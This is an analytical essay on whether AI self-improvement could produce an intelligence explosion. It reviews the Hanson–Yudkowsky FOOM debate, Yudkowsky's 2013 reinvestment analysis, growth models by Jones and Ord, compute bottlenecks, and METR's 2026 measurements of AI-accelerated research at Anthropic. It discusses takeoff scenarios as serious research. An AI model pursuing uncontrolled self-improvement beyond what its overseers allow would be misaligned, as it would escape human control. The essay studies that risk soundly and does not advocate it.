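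In *AI Go Foom*, Hanson tried to summarize Yudkowsky's argument. A machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its hardware, so it should improve faster than a brain can, and faster still as it becomes more intelligent. A system with a higher growth rate eventually overtakes any rival. Yudkowsky replied that if curves that fit the history of evolution and technology also apply to an AI that puts much of its effort into improving itself, the AI's ability will stay flat below a certain level and grow explosively above it.

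Hanson objected most directly to the mathematics in the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*. If "recursive" means that growth accelerates, he wrote, it is an open question whether any particular scenario is recursive. If it means only that several factors reinforce one another in a loop, the open question is whether growth accelerates, since some loops do not cause that. If it means that the growth equation gains a further power, the open question is which kinds of AI would add one.

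Yudkowsky replied that he meant the replacement of y = F(t) by dy/dt = F(y), and that the new equation need not explode. This clarified the definition, but he conceded most of the point, because someone must still show that the second equation describes a real AI and that its F is steep enough. Hanson added that in real economies dozens of factors reinforce one another, and the total usually grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model with two such factors and no diminishing returns can easily grow to infinity because of what it leaves out.

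### History against mechanism

Much of the debate was about what counts as evidence. Hanson wanted to rely on ideas that economists had tested for decades against data on growth and innovation. Yudkowsky's theory of optimization had not been tested in this way. Hanson argued that new theories are easy to invent, so people should test them on familiar cases before applying them to a distant future.

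Yudkowsky answered that past data can fit several theories that disagree about the future. Chip speeds, for example, have risen exponentially both with calendar time and with the time researchers spend thinking. The two descriptions fit equally well as long as brains run at a constant speed, but their predictions diverge once the researchers themselves think faster. He asked how anyone could have foreseen the arrival of human intelligence using only ideas tested before it happened, and Hanson conceded that an observer in that position might not have had enough to go on.

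Hanson offered his own growth model, in which computers can replace workers. Yudkowsky objected that it ignored minds faster than human ones. Hanson said economists usually begin with a single quantity of labour, which covers both the number of workers and how fast each one thinks. Yudkowsky thought this hid a crucial difference, since a hundred researchers cannot do in one year what one researcher can do in a hundred years, just as nine women cannot have a baby in one month.

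Hanson restated his position in *Foom Debate, Again*. He granted that AIs able to redesign their own minds would be a new factor, but argued that one more factor is unlikely to produce a FOOM. Dozens have come and gone over the last few million years, while overall growth has risen suddenly and lastingly only three times. He called this a "useful if weak" starting point, which is a fair description of an argument based on three events. The conclusion also depends on which events are used for comparison. Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the origin of life, after which a single lineage took over the planet. His reasoning shows how a trend might break, but gives no figure for how far growth would depart from it.

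### Insights, content and sharing

Hanson thought that locality depended largely on what makes an AI capable. He distinguished a system's architecture, meaning its most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small pieces that developers can add or replace. A single project might find the key insights first if a few deep insights into architecture matter most, but it can hardly get far ahead if content matters most, because thousands of developers then contribute to progress. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each doubling a system's power, would multiply it about a million times, and he thought even that was nowhere near enough. In his experience of AI research, he had mostly seen a few old ideas rearranged.

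Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which programmers entered common-sense facts into a huge database by hand. Yudkowsky thought Cyc understood almost nothing. If someone replaced its English words with meaningless symbols, he argued, little would remain except some simple mathematics. He expected an AI to learn most of its content for itself.

Yudkowsky also expected AIs to have trouble sharing what they learned. Researchers were building systems on incompatible designs, and even two AIs with the same code might form different internal concepts after seeing the same apple. An improvement would then stay with the AI that made it. Hanson replied that new technologies usually appear in many forms and then settle on a few standards, which make sharing easier.

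Secrecy could keep growth local even where sharing is technically easy. In *Emulations Go Foom*, Hanson considered a future in which engineers scan human brains and run them as software. He expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Investors would invest heavily in the race after the first success, and he doubted that the leader would be much more than a year ahead. The leader would soon sell emulations despite the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be so large.

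Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, thought that a one-year lead could be decisive. A government might scan a few loyal experts and run millions of copies with the same aims. Hanson answered that even twins fight, and that companies seeking profit would choose people for their skills. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the stakes would leave a company with such a lead in private hands. Yudkowsky imagined a race in which the leader is one day ahead and its emulated researchers run 10,000 times as fast as people, so they do 27 years of thinking in that day. His example assumes that advanced nanotechnology already supplies the computers, but it exposes a gap in Hanson's argument, because Hanson measures a lead in calendar time and not by how much work can be done in that time.

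### The 2011 debate and later verdicts

The two men debated in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm, where the phrase "brain in a box in a basement" came up often. Yudkowsky said that each year had added to the evidence against Cyc. In a post after the event, Hanson conceded that Cyc might contain too little information or hold it in the wrong format. But he still argued that AI successes come when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, and that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast content and computing power.

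By 2013 Yudkowsky had softened one claim, acknowledging that chess programs had benefited from shared techniques, but he still expected improvements to stay mostly local. Hanson still did not consider the danger urgent in September 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk because people would know more about the problem later.

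About fifteen years after the debate, *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* compared the predictions that events had tested by then and concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better overall.

| Question | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Hanson in 2008 | Closer so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first? | AI | Brain emulations, by a small margin | Yudkowsky |
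| Can AI systems easily share what they learn? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Does an improvement to one AI help others? | Rarely | Yes | Hanson |
| What matters most for progress? | Better algorithms | Content and computing power | Hanson |

The verdict on sharing is convincing. Most AI systems now use neural networks, many of them built on the same design, the transformer, and developers routinely adapt a network trained for one task to another. But although companies can share their work, they may not choose to, and a project that keeps its methods secret can still stay ahead.

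The importance of computing power counts more heavily against Yudkowsky. In 2008 he roughly estimated that a desktop computer of the time could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. Between 2012 and 2020, the computing power used in machine-learning projects doubled about every six months, growing roughly 65,000-fold, and much of the progress depended on this growth. In a 2008 post, he also listed ways people hope to build AI without understanding intelligence, including buying a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and running the best neural networks on it. AI companies later did something close to this.

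Hanson was also wrong about how AI would get its content. He dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, without needing a database like Cyc. But he also said that an AI would have to inherit large parts of what people already know, and language models get that knowledge from the text.

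These results make a takeoff in a basement much less likely, since a small project would have to buy, rent or steal a lot of hardware. They are less relevant to a company that owns large data centres and uses its AI systems to design their successors. Such a company controls far more of the process than Engelbart's team did, although it still needs chips and electricity from outside.

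## Whether the gains compound: Yudkowsky's 2013 analysis and later models

Hanson and Yudkowsky never settled how much an AI would gain by improving itself. Five years after their debate, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) treated this as the main open question about Good's argument. He called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more a system improves by putting its gains in thinking power back into improving itself. A system can invest in more computing power, faster chips or better algorithms, and the return is the extra thinking it can then devote to the next round of improvement.

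Yudkowsky deliberately left motive out of his analysis and asked how fast an agent could improve if it tried its hardest and met only the obstacles that already exist, such as the firewalls on people's computers. He accepted Omohundro's view that most goals give a system a reason to become more capable, but he also thought a skilled designer could build an AI that preferred to improve slowly. If even an agent trying its hardest would improve slowly, nobody would need to design one that holds back. He also wanted to avoid a circular argument in which people say that monitoring will prevent an explosion and, when someone questions the monitoring, reply that an explosion is impossible.

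### The first nuclear pile

Yudkowsky introduced the idea of returns with the example of the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started up in a Chicago rackets court on 2 December 1942. Whether a chain reaction grows depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. The number of neutrons grows exponentially if k is above 1, and the reaction dies out if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later. Those 14 doublings increased the number of neutrons about 16,000-fold.

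The time between generations matters as much as k. About 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. Without them k was 0.9946, so these delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction could grow. If k had been 1.0006 for the prompt neutrons alone, the total would have doubled every tenth of a second.

Fermi could predict what the pile would do because he understood neutrons, but nobody understands thinking well enough to calculate a k for it. Yudkowsky did not claim that minds behave like uranium, and he hoped only to find out roughly which of three cases applies.

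In the "intelligence fizzle", k is below 1. Most search problems grow exponentially, so each gain in performance takes many times more computing power than the last. If an AI invests work w in itself and gets back log(w), reinvesting that return gives log(w + log(w)). With natural logarithms and w = 1,000, the first return is 6.908 and the second only 6.915. The sequence settles quickly because Yudkowsky adds only the latest return to the original 1,000. A system that accumulated all its returns would keep improving, but it would reach only about 1,720 after 100 rounds.

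In the "intelligence combustion", k is slightly above 1. The world economy has grown no faster than roughly exponentially for decades, even though it is full of intelligent people who reinvest what they gain. On this view, AI adds to the same process, but one AI contributes little compared with billions of people, so growth speeds up gradually as machines take over more of the work. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this position to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.

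In the "intelligence explosion", k is far above 1 and each round of reinvestment is short. Human inventors have never been able to spend their profits on larger or faster brains, but an AI could, so its growth should be much steeper than theirs. It would also begin with quick improvements, such as rewriting its code or renting computers, and would not have to wait for new chip factories.

### Chess, brains and economic growth

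Computer chess offers evidence for both the fizzle and the explosion. Ratings rise only linearly as computing power grows exponentially, as Thorstad also noted, but the programs have improved too. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations per second. Yudkowsky compared it with Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 on a desktop processor running at 2.4 billion. Deep Rybka's 500-point lead means expected odds of about 18 to 1 in its favor, even though it had a fifth of the computing speed. However, chess programs can't work on their own code. Human programmers made these improvements, so the gains measure the returns on human work.

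Yudkowsky relied most on the evolution of the human brain. If returns had fallen steeply, each advance should have taken far longer than the one before, but the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified" and acknowledged that biologists may have singled out *Homo erectus* for its distance in time rather than its intelligence. Even a careful version of the comparison would not show what returns a designer would get.

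Yudkowsky's third body of evidence is economic growth. People achieved it with essentially unimproved brains, and he inferred that better brains would make it faster. A sceptic can answer that past growth depended on a continual increase in the number of minds. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, but Yudkowsky himself doubted that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He cited an estimate that the growth of American total-factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, fell from 0.75 to 0.25 per cent a year after the 1970s.

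These records measure different things, and Yudkowsky warned against choosing one as the model for AI. He borrowed a point from the economist Robert Lucas. In the United States, unemployment and inflation had moved in opposite directions while the central bank restrained inflation, but that relationship shifted when the bank stopped and employers and workers changed their expectations. The trend in chip speeds, Yudkowsky's example in 2008, may shift similarly when the designers change. Minds running a million times as fast as ours would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds, and he doubted that they would still need eighteen months for each new generation of chips.

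Yudkowsky proposed that each side write down its return curve, meaning how much improvement a given investment produces, and say which observations would refute it. Those who believe in logarithmic returns would then have to explain why Intel's chip speeds grew exponentially as its research spending did, and doubled in less time than the spending. Believers in steep returns would have to explain the slowdown in productivity.

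### Power-law growth

The simplest return curve makes the rate of improvement depend on a power of the current level:

dA/dt = cA^p

A is the system's capability and c sets the initial pace. The exponent p determines whether the gains compound. If p is 1, A grows exponentially, as the neutrons did in Fermi's pile. If p is below 1, growth continues but the percentage gain falls every year. If p is above 1, the percentage gain rises, and A becomes infinite in a finite time. The table starts with A = 1 and c = 0.1 a year.

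| Years elapsed | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 6 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 2.50 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10.00 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

After three years the highest figure is only 8 per cent above the lowest, a difference that noise in the benchmarks could easily hide. By the time the curves clearly differ, little time is left before the steepest one shoots upward.

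Recent models derive p from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which the philosopher Toby Ord published with the research organisation Forethought on 28 August 2026, sets out the derivation. In Jones's model, progress depends on the number of researchers L and on the technology they already have:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here δ is the productivity of a researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated effort, since twice as many researchers usually make less than twice as much progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research and that A is their efficiency. The labour available is the computing power C multiplied by A, and substituting CA for L gives:

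dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

So p equals 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. With C fixed, growth accelerates only if λ is greater than β. For example, p is 1.2 if λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, and 0.8 if the two values are swapped.

Ord noted that this is strictly an "efficiency explosion", because A adds more labour of the same quality. He regarded it as something of a lower bound, since the AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky had ranked the quality of minds' design first, then their speed and size, and then their number, so he would also expect such a model to underestimate growth.

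Ord's main addition is the generation time, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. The equations above assume that every tiny gain immediately contributes to the next, but a new AI model takes months to design and train. If the p = 2 system in the table could apply its gains only once a year, it would reach about 6.1 in year ten instead of becoming infinite, but it would still pass 16,000 in year fifteen. Ord concluded that growth is normally faster than exponential but never infinite when returns increase and the generation time has a minimum.

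Ord expected generation times to have a minimum. An AI can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but changing the way developers train a model takes months, and replacing today's chip-making machines could take decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of the system, so they would soon run out of improvements. He therefore thought it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortens the loop, continue exponentially at a much higher rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally level off.

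This doesn't make the process safe. Even if AI sped up progress tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, ten years of progress would happen in one.

### Would scarce computing power stop the loop?

Researchers test ideas by running experiments, which need chips. AI systems can multiply research labour, but they can't quickly increase the supply of chips. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose labour and computing power are equally important at the start, and labour then rises a hundredfold while computing power stays the same.

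| σ | Research speed compared with before |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | About the same |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times |
| 2 | 30 times |

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made a first estimate of σ for leading AI research, using data on research computing power and wages. In the paper's baseline model, the two inputs are strong substitutes, so a shortage of chips might not stop the loop. An alternative model accounts for experiments on the largest models needing more computing power every year. There σ is about zero, so extra thinking achieves very little without extra chips.

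The two results differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, and the limited data could not settle which is right. If a method that works in a small model usually works in a large one, AI researchers can make rapid progress with the chips they have. But every test takes a lot of computing power if important methods show their value only at full scale. Whitfill and Wu planned randomised trials to get a better estimate.

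Chips are only one possible bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) separates two ways better algorithms affect research. They change how hard the next algorithm is to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which helps with the search. The second effect is weaker if people still have to do part of the work, or if chips for experiments or for running the AI systems are scarce. A shortage of training data or training compute would limit the systems' capabilities.

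In the model from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better technology raises the amount of AI research that each chip can do and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. The second effect can matter more. If people must still do a tenth of the work, the speed-up is at most tenfold, as in Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks, but if their share falls to a hundredth, the limit rises to a hundredfold. The model leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, so it doesn't show whether these would stop an explosion.

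### Progress measured in 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that a model has a predicted 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. OpenAI's GPT-5, which METR added to its results in August 2025, had a time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models were quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable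 Tasks* (2026), METR had added much longer tasks, and some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

Results were weaker on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, but its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. This matters for the feedback loop because research includes choosing what to work on. If models keep improving mainly at checkable tasks, human judgment may become the bottleneck.

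Exponential improvement also says little about compounding, because other inputs are growing too. AI companies have been adding both computing power and researchers.

Growing inputs can produce exponential progress without any feedback. Suppose that each researcher adds the same fixed amount to A every year, however advanced A already is, and that the number of researchers doubles annually. If A starts at 1 and the first year's work adds 1, the next years add 2, 4 and 8, and A goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. A doubles every year, just as it could if the gains compounded, but if the number of researchers stops growing, A gains only a fixed amount each year and growth becomes linear.

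AI progress can also accelerate for reasons other than self-improvement. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, reported that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributed the change to companies starting to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful answers. It predicted that the pace would fall once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of their computing budgets. If that explanation is right, the acceleration came from a temporary surge in spending on one method and is not evidence that AI was speeding up its own improvement.

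A better test would look for faster progress that faster growth in computing power can't explain. METR attempted this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, between August and October 2026. It examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and was confident that training compute did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

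The doubling is uncertain. Lorica reported a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. The main figure comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores, and changing its scale could make the same progress look steadier or more sudden. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so outsiders can't check the rest of the case. METR saw no clear bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns ahead, but Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) noted that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks.

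If the estimate is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explained why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra treated capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. If each had contributed half of the growth and compute keeps its old pace, software must improve three times as fast for capability to grow twice as fast. Finding better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and σ is 1, tripling the pace of software improvement with the same chips takes nine times the labour.

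Cotra estimated a speed-up of four to nine times. She raised her guess for October to about ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because people often misjudge their own productivity and the calculation assumes a value of σ that Whitfill and Wu could not establish. Cotra argued that better models should speed researchers up further, and that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

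Tom Davidson, who studies AI takeoff at Forethought, was more cautious. He divided the loop into three stages: better AI supplies more research labour, the labour increases total research effort, and the effort produces better AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thought METR's finding greatly strengthened the case for the first stage. It also counted against the view that a shortage of chips already cancels any gain in labour, since progress had doubled without faster growth in computing power. But chips could still become the limit somewhat later, and some algorithms may work only in models too large to train today. He thought the evidence "still could go either way".

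These readings lead to different predictions, which is what Yudkowsky asked for in 2013. If the gains compound, the speed-up at Anthropic should keep rising well past twofold, even if its supply of chips grows no faster than before. If chips are the limit, the speed-up should level off. Davidson expected full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even without compounding, so a speed-up of that size is consistent with both readings.
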